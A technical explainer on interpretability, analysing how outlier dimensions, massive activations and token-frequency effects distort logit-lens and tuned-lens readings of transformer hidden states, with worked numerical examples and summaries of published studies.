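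Suppose the ordinary coordinates put "salt" ahead of "sugar" by 8 logits as the next token when the divisor is 1. After softmax, "salt" is $e^8$, or about 2,980, times as likely as "sugar". If the divisor is 15.7 instead, the gap shrinks to 0.51 and "salt" is only 1.67 times as likely, even though the ordinary coordinates haven't changed.

The outlier, now 63.9, is still by far the largest coordinate. If the outlier's entry in the unembedding matrix is 0.05 higher for "sugar" than for "salt", "sugar" gains 63.9 × 0.05 ≈ 3.2 logits relative to "salt". "Sugar" now leads by 2.7 logits and is about 15 times as probable as "salt".

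For any two tokens $a$ and $b$ and an outlier dimension $k$, the logit gap under RMSNorm is

$$z_a - z_b = \frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_{i \neq k} g_i x_i\,(u_{ia}-u_{ib}) + g_k x_k\,(u_{ka}-u_{kb})\right]$$

where $g_i$ is the gain of coordinate $i$ and $u_{ia}$ is the entry of the unembedding matrix for coordinate $i$ and token $a$. Since $s$ divides both terms, it can't change which token leads. The ranking depends only on the bracket, where the outlier contributes 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 logits for "sugar" against 8 for "salt". A difference of just over 0.008 between the two entries would already have put "sugar" ahead.

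The table repeats the calculation for outliers of different sizes.

| Outlier | Divisor | Lead of "salt" from ordinary coordinates | Gain of "sugar" from the outlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 7.91 | 0.49 | "salt" about 1,650 times as probable |
| 100 | 1.86 | 4.31 | 2.70 | "salt" 5 times as probable |
| 160 | 2.69 | 2.97 | 2.97 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 0.51 | 3.19 | "sugar" 15 times as probable |
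| 10,000 | 156 | 0.05 | 3.20 | "sugar" 23 times as probable |

Once the outlier passes 1,000, increasing it further hardly changes its own term but continues to shrink everything else. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that after RMSNorm and before the gains, no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here.

### Effects on probability and on rank

Enlarging the divisor flattens the probabilities but keeps the order of the tokens, just as raising the sampling temperature does. Measures based on rank, such as the top prediction or the correct token's position in the list, therefore stay the same, while entropy, perplexity and the top token's probability change. The outlier's own term can change all of these measures.

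In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the flattening effect at the model's final output. They studied "entropy neurons", units in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. For each neuron, they replaced its activation with its mean and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the measurement with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value.

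Holding the divisor fixed made little difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons, so most of their effect came through the divisor. Similar neurons in LLaMA2-7B changed the entropy of the output but had little effect on the top prediction. The effect is mild in normal use. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. A massive activation would affect a lens reading through the same mechanism, but much more strongly, though neither study tested this.

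In models with LayerNorm, flattening alone can change the ranking of tokens. LayerNorm adds its learned offsets after the division, so a larger divisor shrinks every contribution to the logits except theirs. If the offsets favour "sugar" by 1 logit, "salt" still leads by 7 overall without the outlier. With the outlier's larger divisor, "sugar" leads by 0.49, even if the outlier has no direct effect on either token's logit.

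A large coordinate changes the probabilities only if the amount it adds to the logits differs between tokens. If its unembedding entry were 0.3 for every token, it would add about 19 to every logit and leave the probabilities unchanged. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removes this shared component before analysing the unembedding matrix.

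These differences also determine whether an outlier raises or lowers the entropy. Suppose the logits for a vocabulary of $V$ = 32,000 tokens follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For moderate $\sigma$, the entropy in bits is approximately

$$H \approx \log_2 V - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\ln 2}$$

With $\sigma = 3$, this gives an entropy of 8.5 bits. Dividing the logits by 15.7 raises the entropy to 14.9 bits, almost the maximum of 15.0. But if the outlier's unembedding entries have a standard deviation of 0.05 across the vocabulary, its term in the logits lowers the entropy to 7.6 bits. The reading then looks slightly more confident than the original, although the ordinary coordinates contribute almost nothing to it.

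Entropy readings are therefore hard to interpret if an outlier's size changes between layers. Suppose an outlier of 100 disappears from one layer to the next and the other coordinates stay the same. If the outlier's direct contribution to the logits is negligible, the probability ratio between "salt" and "sugar" jumps from 75 to 2,980. A plot of entropy by layer would suggest that the model had become much more certain, even though only the outlier had changed.

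*TriLens* (2026) uses the lens entropy at every layer to detect hallucinations. It applies the final normalisation to the hidden state, and separately to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, without further centring or rescaling, so its entropies include whatever large coordinates contribute. A detector can still work with this signal, but a change in entropy doesn't necessarily mean a change in what the model would predict.

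### What the learned gains can correct

The gain of an outlier dimension multiplies its value after the division, so a small gain can shrink the outlier's own term but can't undo the flattening. With a gain of 0.06 in the example, the outlier adds only 0.19 logits to "sugar" instead of 3.2. "Salt" leads again by 0.32 logits, a probability ratio of about 1.4. Even a gain of 0 would raise that ratio only to 1.67, far below the original 2,980.

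The value of 0.06 comes from *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), which describes a model trained with an extra learned scaling before RMSNorm. In one coordinate, this scaling reached 7.19, while the ordinary gain after the division was only 0.06. The paper argues that the large value is there to shrink the other coordinates, and that the model then dampens it because the value has no further use.

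Gains can also have the opposite effect. In the first layer of LLaMA-13B, the number of outlier dimensions rose sharply after normalisation, and *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this to the learned gains. Replacing unusual gains with fixed values reduced the number of outliers. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that the LayerNorm gains of BERT's outlier dimensions were among the largest or the smallest. None of these results concerns the final normalisation of a current model, so a researcher using the lens has to look up the relevant gain.

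For the original logit-lens plots in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist normalised the hidden states but decoded them without applying the learned gains and offsets. Later work uses a formula that includes both. The two versions can rank tokens differently for the same hidden state, especially if an outlier dimension has an unusual gain.

There is no particular reason to expect a small final gain for massive activations, because the model learned its final gains on final hidden states, where these values have mostly disappeared. But the unembedding matrix may give them little weight anyway. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) merged LLaMA2-13B's final gains into its unembedding matrix, ranked the directions of the residual stream by how much weight the matrix gives them, and called the lowest 5% "dark". The feed-forward block of layer 3 writes a huge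 vector at the first token, and this vector lies almost completely in the dark directions.

In this model, a massive activation should therefore mostly flatten the reading at the first token and contribute little to the logits directly. Cancedda didn't measure the entropy of that reading, so this is an inference. The ranking of tokens could still change, because even a small part of the vector outside the dark directions might outweigh the ordinary coordinates.

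### Which tokens are affected

A massive activation distorts the reading only at the token that carries it. The lens skips the late blocks that normally cancel these values, so the final normalisation receives values it rarely receives in normal use. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that only the last block cancels them in Llama 3 8B, so even a reading taken just before that block is affected.

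The first token's hidden state doesn't always return fully to a normal length. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that it was more than 1,000 times as long as the other tokens' hidden states in the middle layers, and less than 10 times as long near the output. In most models, the ratio fell mainly because the other hidden states grew, while the first token's stayed long.

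The distortion at a sink token can be much stronger than in the example. Ordinary values in LLaMA2-7B have a median magnitude of about 0.2, so their standard deviation is about 0.3 if they are normally distributed. A massive activation of 2,557 then raises the divisor from 0.3 to 40 and shrinks a gap of 8 logits to 0.06. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that sink tokens in this model point in nearly the same direction after normalisation. The lens should therefore give almost the same reading at the first token and at the first full stop, regardless of the text.

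The lens can work well at other tokens in the same model and layers. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* applied it to the last token of "The capital of Germany is". Words for "city" appeared at layer 11 and "Berlin" at layer 19. The probability of "Berlin" rose from below 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. The post discusses only a few prompts and reports no accuracy, but its result fits the arithmetic, because "is" is not a sink token.

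Cancedda's measurements give a rough limit on how much the dark directions flatten readings at ordinary tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, the dark part of a hidden state was on average less than 0.75 times as long as the rest. For an average token, the dark part therefore enlarges the divisor by a factor of at most $\sqrt{1+0.75^2} = 1.25$, which would reduce a gap of 8 to no less than 6.4.

Persistent outliers are a bigger problem because they affect readings at nearly every position, so excluding sink tokens doesn't help. However, if a persistent outlier is still present in the final hidden state, the model has learned gains and unembedding entries that suit its size there. The lens is then wrong to the extent that the outlier's size differs in earlier layers. Some outliers also make frequent words more likely at the output, which biases the reading towards those words.

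The difference between the two kinds matters when lens results are averaged over whole texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed lens perplexity on Wikipedia text for several models. It fell from more than 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the output, improving little in the first half of the layers and most steeply in the last 15%. The massive activations also fade in those last layers, but this overlap alone doesn't show that the two changes are connected.

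But a single sink token can't change such an average much. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the lens has a perplexity of 15. If the reading at one token becomes completely flat over a vocabulary of 32,000, the perplexity rises only to about 15.1. The high values in early layers must come mostly from ordinary tokens, where the lens may decode the hidden state poorly or the model may not yet have computed a good prediction.

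### The failures that Belrose and colleagues measured

The best-known evidence that the logit lens can fail comes from 2023. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens systematically favours certain tokens. They averaged its probabilities over many positions, did the same for the final output, and compared the two averages $q_\ell$ and $p$:

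$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The lens therefore gave tokens 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability that the final output did, on a geometric average weighted by $p$. For comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Flattening alone could produce a bias of this size, so the figure doesn't show whether the lens ranked tokens wrongly. A completely flat reading over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits. If the average final output had an entropy of 11 bits, the flat reading's bias would be 4.6 bits, because it gives too much probability to rare tokens.

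Belrose and colleagues also found poor readings in BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of these models, the top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist had found that the readings almost never resembled the input.

This failure concerns which token ranks first, and a single outlier dimension is unlikely to cause it. If that dimension's term dominates the logits, the top prediction is the token with the highest unembedding entry for that coordinate, or the lowest if the coordinate's value is negative, so it can't be a different input token at every position. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states still contain much of the input token's own vector, although Belrose and colleagues did not test this.

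They did point to outlier dimensions as one possible problem. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together. To compare the covariance matrices $A$ and $B$ of two layers, they used

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

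One coordinate can determine this similarity almost entirely. Suppose two layers have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the layers' similarity is 1. If one coordinate instead has a standard deviation of 100 in only one of the layers, the similarity falls to 0.02. If it has a standard deviation of 100 in both layers, the similarity stays above 0.999 even when the remaining coordinates vary in completely different ways.

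Belrose and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the two outlier dimensions. The matrices still became less similar the further apart the layers were, and in many cases the final layer differed sharply from the ones before it. So later layers represent information differently from earlier ones, even apart from the outliers. The unembedding matrix fits the final layer, so this difference could make the lens misread earlier layers even in a model without outlier dimensions.

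They say only that perplexity might be misleadingly high if the lens relies on the presence or absence of particular outlier dimensions, and they didn't remove these dimensions and recompute it. They suggest that perplexity could also be high because the updates of later layers may not average to zero, so the lens leaves out a constant the model relies on. Their proposed remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for both this constant and the drift.

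In an earlier attempt at a remedy, nostalgebraist applied GPT-Neo's last layer before decoding instead of skipping it. This meant decoding $h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)$, where $F_L$ is the last layer's update, and it helped only partly. The same variant might remove massive activations from readings at sink tokens in a model like Llama 3 8B, whose last block cancels them, but no study discussed here has tested this.

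### A direct test of the outlier explanation

More recent measurements also do not show how much outliers contribute. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the top-1 accuracy of the logit lens and the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |

Accuracy depends only on which token ranks first. Without LayerNorm's offsets, a larger divisor shrinks every logit by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't explain the gap in accuracy. Outlier terms could have changed which token the logit lens ranked first, but so could the drift that Belrose and colleagues found.

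Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation from forming in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first feed-forward block's update at the first token. Entropy in the middle layers then stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. This entropy measures how the hidden states of a text spread over different directions, so it doesn't show how the lens spreads probability over the vocabulary. The intervention also eliminated the attention sink, which changed the computation at other tokens.

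A cleaner test would edit only the copy of the hidden state that goes into the lens, leaving the model's own run unchanged. Zeroing the outlier before normalisation removes both of its effects, and in the example "salt" leads by 8 logits again. Zeroing it after the division removes only its own term, and "salt" leads by 0.51 logits. Comparing these two readings with the unedited one would separate flattening from changes in rank.

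For a persistent outlier, the coordinate's average value at the final layer would be a better replacement than zero, because the coordinate is usually about that size when it reaches the final normalisation. The researcher should report entropy and top-1 accuracy separately for sink tokens and ordinary tokens, and repeat the edit on random coordinates as a control. None of the studies discussed here includes such a comparison.

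## Why lens readings lean towards frequent tokens

The final hidden state has its own outlier dimensions, which in most models raise the logits of very common words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state, which usually lacks those outlier values. Common words can therefore appear too rarely or too often in the reading, depending on the model and the method.

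### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

The main evidence comes from *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025). They took 50,000 non-overlapping fragments of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the first 100 words of each fragment to eight models and checked whether each model's top prediction matched the first token of the last word.

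To find outlier dimensions, Macocco and colleagues ranked the absolute values of all last-layer coordinates over all fragments and called the top 1% extreme. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median value was extreme, so these outliers persist across at least half the inputs. The researchers found no massive activations in the last layer of any of the models.

They then set the outlier dimensions to zero and, in a separate test, zeroed all the others. They appear to have done this after the final normalisation, so zeroing the outliers removed only their own terms from the logits and left the divisor unchanged.

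| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
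| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Zeroing as many random coordinates as there are outlier dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia 12B predicted "the" for 15,272 fragments and "a" for 5,015, and was right 4.7% of the time. With only 36 random coordinates left, it predicted about 7,250 distinct tokens and was almost never right. A model that favors common words regardless of the input will sometimes be right, because "the" or "a" is the correct answer for 7.5% of the fragments.

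The last three models in the table depart from the pattern. In OPT and Gemma, zeroing the outlier dimensions hardly affects accuracy, and their contributions to the logits of the tokens they favour sum to almost zero. In Stable LM, zeroing them lowers accuracy a lot, but the model then predicts fewer distinct tokens instead of more.

Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often each model predicted a token against how often the token occurs in the corpus, with both axes logarithmic. For Pythia 12B the slope was 1.35, so a token ten times as frequent as another was the top prediction about 22 times as often. Without the outlier dimensions the slope was 0.74, or about 5.5 times as often. Even a perfectly calibrated model could have a slope above 1, because the likeliest single token in an uncertain context is usually a common one, so common tokens would be the top prediction more often than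 they occur.

### How a few coordinates favour common words

Each coordinate adds to a token's logit the product of its normalised value and the token's entry for that coordinate in the unembedding matrix. For most coordinates, these entries have little correlation with word frequency, but for many outlier dimensions the correlation is clearly positive or negative. If such a dimension has nearly the same large value in every context, it adds nearly the same amount to a given token's logit each time. This amount tends to be larger for common tokens when the value and the correlation have the same sign.

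Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions raise the logits of common words even when the model predicts a rare one. In contexts where Pythia 12B predicted "States", these dimensions still added about 5 logits to "the", roughly as much as in contexts where the model predicted a common word, and only a little to "States". The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates together favoured it more strongly. The same held for the other tokens they tested and for the other four models that follow the main pattern.

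The outlier dimensions therefore act much like a bias on the output, which the other coordinates must outweigh for the model to predict a rarer word. Many coordinates of ordinary size also correlate with word frequency, but Macocco and colleagues did not test what happens without those.

The large values come from fixed weights. In Pythia 12B, 20 of the 39 unusually large offsets in the final LayerNorm belong to outlier dimensions, as do 16 of the 52 unusually large gains. The last feed-forward block also adds large values to these dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, the large values seem to come from the last feed-forward block alone.

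Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that the model favored common words before it developed most of its outlier dimensions. After 500 steps it had only one, yet it predicted just 667 distinct tokens and overused words like "the", "that" and "and". By step 3,000 it had 22 outlier dimensions, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points at the end of training. The outlier dimensions seem to have taken over a function that the model first performed by other means.

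### The opposite result in BERT

Puccetti and colleagues, who linked BERT's outliers to the frequency of the input token, also tested how the outliers affect the model's predictions. They set the LayerNorm gains and offsets of the outlier dimensions to zero in every layer and had BERT fill in masked words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. BERT then predicted common tokens more often and rare tokens less often, and RoBERTa behaved similarly.

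Macocco and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. They studied decoders, while Puccetti and colleagues studied an encoder, and the two teams used different criteria to identify outlier dimensions.

A difference between the interventions could also explain the result, though no one has tested this. Zeroing a coordinate at the end changes only how the model turns its final hidden state into logits. Zeroing it in all 12 layers disrupts the model's computation, including attention, so the model has less information about the context and would probably predict common words more often.

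BERT's fallback to frequent words could come from its output stage, which has its own LayerNorm that the intervention left intact. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that the offsets of this LayerNorm push BERT's predictions towards frequent words. This fixed push would have more influence when the signal from the context is weaker.

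Outliers may also suppress common words in some decoders. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which outliers suppress stop words (very common function words). The direction of the effect therefore needs checking in each model.

### What an intermediate reading leaves out

Most last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. Macocco and colleagues did not apply the logit lens, so the consequences for it are inferred.

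Suppose that at the final layer the outlier dimensions add 5 logits to "the" and 1 to "States", while the other coordinates add 4 to "the" and 10 to "States". "States" wins by 11 to 9. Some layers earlier, the other coordinates add 4 to "the" and only 6 to "States". With the usual contribution from the outlier dimensions, "the" would lead by 9 to 7. If the outlier values don't exist yet, the lens ranks "States" first, and a researcher might conclude that the model's prediction was already settled. Without the 5 logits from the outlier dimensions, the odds of "the" against a token they don't affect are about 148 times lower.

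This would be a concrete case of the missing constant that *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* discusses. Other large coordinates may also bias the lens reading. The model learned its unembedding entries for the values that reach the final layer, so an outlier that exists only in the middle layers could favour common words, rare words or an arbitrary mixture.

The offsets of the final LayerNorm have the opposite effect, because the lens applies them in full at every layer. Kobayashi and colleagues removed the offsets and measured how far the model's average prediction was from the word frequencies in its training corpus. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in GPT-2 XL. The offsets therefore account for much of GPT-2 Small's preference for common words, but little of GPT-2 XL's.

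A massive activation could make the logit lens show common words whatever the text. It increases the divisor in LayerNorm, which shrinks the other activations but not the offsets that LayerNorm adds after dividing, so the logits approach the product of the offsets and the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, that product has a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. A reading at a sink token in this model should therefore show mostly common words, unless the outlier's own term outweighs the offsets. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama, have no such offsets.

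In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) sorted each model's vocabulary by frequency and recorded which tokens the logit lens ranked first at each layer. In the early layers, most of the top tokens were outside the 1,000 most common, and the lens gave common tokens far less probability than the final output did.

Chance alone may explain this, though the missing outlier values could also contribute. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 98% lie outside the 1,000 most frequent, so a reading that picked its first token at random would nearly always pick a rare one. Gupta and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the lens's failure to decode early layers and to the large number of rare tokens.

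### Token-frequency neurons

The last feed-forward block, which the lens skips, also contains neurons that adjust the logits according to word frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found these "token frequency neurons" in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average to get a direction $v$ in logit space. Moving along $v$ raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones.

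To find out which neurons work through this direction, they adapted their test for entropy neurons. Instead of holding the divisor fixed, they restored the component of the logits along $v$. If $z$ are the original logits and $z'$ the logits with the neuron's activation at its mean, the restored version is

$$\tilde{z} = z' + \frac{(z-z')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Restoring this component removes a substantial part of the effect on the loss for the token-frequency neurons, but makes little difference for most neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B as well.

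Some of these neurons suppress common tokens. When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M is more active, it makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, which moves the output closer to the corpus frequencies and makes it less confident. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise favours common tokens more than their frequency justifies.

A reading taken before the last block also lacks this correction, so it could overstate common words in some contexts and understate them in others. Macocco and colleagues note that the neurons and the outlier dimensions might be parts of one mechanism, but no one has yet checked this.

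### Provisional guesses or products of the method

The tuned lens gives very different readings of the early layers. It adds a learned matrix and offset, called a translator, before the logit lens. The translator is trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final output. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, compared with about 33% at the final layer. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

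They interpret the common words as provisional guesses. Early layers have gathered little context, so their best prediction is a word that is likely anywhere, and later layers replace it with one that fits the context better. Similarly, Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia 410M was, the closer its final output was to the token frequencies in the corpus.

The alternative is that the translator supplies the common words. Suppose a layer's hidden states contained nothing at all about the next token. The translator could then do no better than give one fixed reading $q$ for every text. If $p_x$ is the final output for text $x$, training looks for the $q$ that minimises the average divergence, and the solution is the average output:

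$$\arg\min_q\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\|\,q)\right] = \mathbb{E}_x[p_x]$$

The first token in that reading would always be a very common one, such as "the". In both accounts, the early hidden state contains little information about the next word. The accounts differ on whether the model has computed a preference for common words at that point or the translator has learned it from the final outputs.

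Gupta and colleagues argue against the second account, but two of their findings are equally compatible with both accounts. The first is that the tuned lens, unlike the logit lens, gave each token about the same average probability as the final layer did, so it didn't inflate common words. The fixed reading above would match those averages perfectly. The second is that common words dominate only the early layers, although the same training objective applies to every layer. The second account can explain this too, because a translator at a late layer has useful information and doesn't need to fall back on averages.

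In Pythia 6.9B, about 80% of the common words that ranked first at layer 1 were replaced by another token by the final layer. These frequent revisions don't settle the matter either. Only about a third of the final predictions are among the ten most common tokens, so a reading that always ranked "the" first would also change in at least two thirds of cases.

Their retraining experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained a new tuned lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. If the translator could set each token's probability independently, a fixed reading would have given "the" about a thousandth of its usual probability, and it would no longer have ranked first.

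However, the translator can't set each token's probability independently, because its offset has only a few thousand numbers for some 50,000 tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found that word frequency lies largely along one direction in GPT-2's unembedding matrix. If Pythia has a similar direction, an offset that raises "a", "of" and "and" also raises "the". Reducing the weight of all common tokens together would be a stronger test. A researcher could also train a translator on shuffled hidden states, so that each one comes from a different text, and see how much of the early preference for common words remains.

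Accuracy gives some idea of where the hidden state starts to affect the lens's readings. In the 12-layer model that *Darkness Visible* examined, the tuned lens predicted 3.5% of tokens correctly from the input embeddings and 9.0% after the first layer. "The" makes up 4% to 5% of the Wikipedia text that Gupta and colleagues used. If the two corpora are similar, the reading of the embeddings is no better than always answering "the", while the reading after the first layer must use some information from the text. The early readings therefore probably combine a fixed preference for common words with a small contribution from the hidden state.

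### Why the rank of the correct token is a weak score

Many lens studies record the rank of the correct token at each layer and treat an improving rank as a sign that the model is approaching its answer. A reading that ignores the text and ranks tokens only by frequency already does well by this measure.

Gupta and colleagues report that the ten most common tokens make up 23% to 25% of Wikipedia text, the next 90 another 16% to 20%, and everything outside the top 1,000 only 35% to 40%. A fixed list of tokens ordered by frequency therefore has the correct token in its top ten about a quarter of the time and in its top 1,000 more than 60% of the time. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale puts the correct token's median rank at roughly 250, compared with 25,000 for a random order of 50,000 tokens. A layer could thus improve the median rank a hundredfold without any information about the text.

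The score also makes the model appear to predict common words at early layers. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual prediction reached rank 1 in the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. They conclude that models need less depth for easy words. But if the lens ranks "the" first at an early layer in every text, then every time the model's final prediction is "the", it will count as an early prediction. Function words may need less computation, but we can't tell from the ranks alone.

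Comparing each reading with the layer's own average corrects for this. For a text $x$ and its correct next token $v$, the gain in bits is

$$G = \log_2 q_\ell(v \mid x) - \log_2 \bar{q}_\ell(v)$$

where $q_\ell(v \mid x)$ is the probability in the reading at layer $\ell$ and $\bar{q}_\ell(v)$ is that token's average probability at the same layer over many texts. A fixed reading has a gain of zero for every token. Suppose "the" ranks first with a probability of 0.06, against an average of 0.05, while in another text "Berlin" ranks 200th with 0.001, against an average of 0.00001. The gain is 0.26 bits for "the" and 6.6 bits for "Berlin", so the second reading contains far more information about its text despite the worse rank.

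*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied a similar correction to a language model that receives images through an adapter. It measured how often "dog" scored higher than "cat" on image patches that showed dogs, then subtracted the rate for patches that showed cats. With the logit lens, "dog" scored higher even on the cat patches until about layer 45. Without the subtraction, that fixed preference would have been mistaken for recognition of the dogs.

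## The tuned lens

The tuned lens applies a learned map, called a translator, to a hidden state before decoding it with the logit lens. Each layer has its own translator. Belrose and colleagues designed the method in 2023 to add the constant that the logit lens omits and to correct for drift between layers. A translator can also remove an outlier, at least if the outlier behaves similarly at every token.

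### From a constant to a matrix

To supply the missing constant, Belrose and colleagues began by adding a learned vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}^{\mathrm{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A constant shifts all hidden states of a layer by the same amount. It can't help when two layers store the same information in different coordinates or at different scales. The full tuned lens therefore also multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

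$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens is the same as the ordinary logit lens when $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, $A_\ell$ has about 16.8 million entries. The final normalisation and the unembedding matrix stay as they are. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took considerably more training and often gave worse perplexity.

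### Outliers at every token

In the earlier example, the ordinary coordinates put "salt" ahead of "sugar" by 8 logits, but an outlier of 1,000 reversed the order and left "sugar" ahead by 2.7. If the outlier is 1,000 at every token and absent from the final layer, an entry of −1,000 in $b$ cancels it, and "salt" leads by 8 again. $b$ can also add outliers that exist only in the final layer, including those that raise the logits of common words.

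Now suppose the outlier is 800 at some tokens and 1,200 at others. Subtracting 1,000 leaves −200 or +200, which is still enough to change the ranking. The matrix $A$ can also shrink the variation. A diagonal entry of 0.01 turns 800 and 1,200 into 8 and 12, and an entry of −10 in $b$ then centres them on zero.

| Translator | Outlier of 800 | Outlier of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | "sugar" leads by 2.6 | "sugar" leads by 2.8 |
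| Constant only | "salt" leads by 5.5 | "sugar" leads by 0.6 |
| Matrix and constant | "salt" leads by 8.1 | "salt" leads by 7.9 |

The variation may contain information that the final layer needs. Suppose the final layer stores this information in another coordinate, as −1 or +1. If the entry of $A$ that connects the outlier dimension to that coordinate is 0.005, and the coordinate's entry in $b$ is −5, the translator converts 800 to −1 and 1,200 to +1. This moves the information to where the unembedding matrix can use it.

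### Outliers only at sink tokens

A massive activation is harder to correct because the tuned lens applies the same translator to every token at a layer. For example, if coordinate $k$ is 1,000 at sink tokens and close to 0 elsewhere, one translator has to work for both.

| Change to coordinate $k$ | Sink token | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| None | "sugar" leads by 2.7 | "salt" leads by 8 |
| Subtract 1,000 | "salt" leads by 8 | "salt" leads by 3.7 |
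| Multiply by 0 | "salt" leads by 8 | "salt" leads by 8 |

Subtracting a constant from the coordinate removes the outlier at sink tokens but creates one of −1,000 at all the others. Multiplying the coordinate by 0 leaves no outlier at either, but deletes what it contributes at ordinary tokens. Multiplying by a small factor such as 0.01 isn't much better, because it leaves an outlier of 10 at sink tokens and keeps only 1% of the ordinary variation.

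The translator could correct its output at sink tokens by ignoring one direction out of 4,096. One direction is enough even if a sink token has several massive activations, because its hidden state is nearly the same for every text. But sink tokens are so rare that this correction would barely reduce the average training loss. Belrose and colleagues trained on chunks of 2,048 tokens. If each chunk has one sink token and the distortion adds 5 bits to the loss there, the correction would save about 0.0024 bits per token on average. If using the direction at ordinary tokens saves more than this, the translator with the lowest loss keeps using it, and its output at the sink token stays wrong.

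A low average loss therefore does not guarantee a sensible reading at the first token. A researcher could train separate translators for sink tokens and ordinary tokens, and use the size of the massive activation to choose between them. None of the studies discussed here tested this.

### Training on the model's own output

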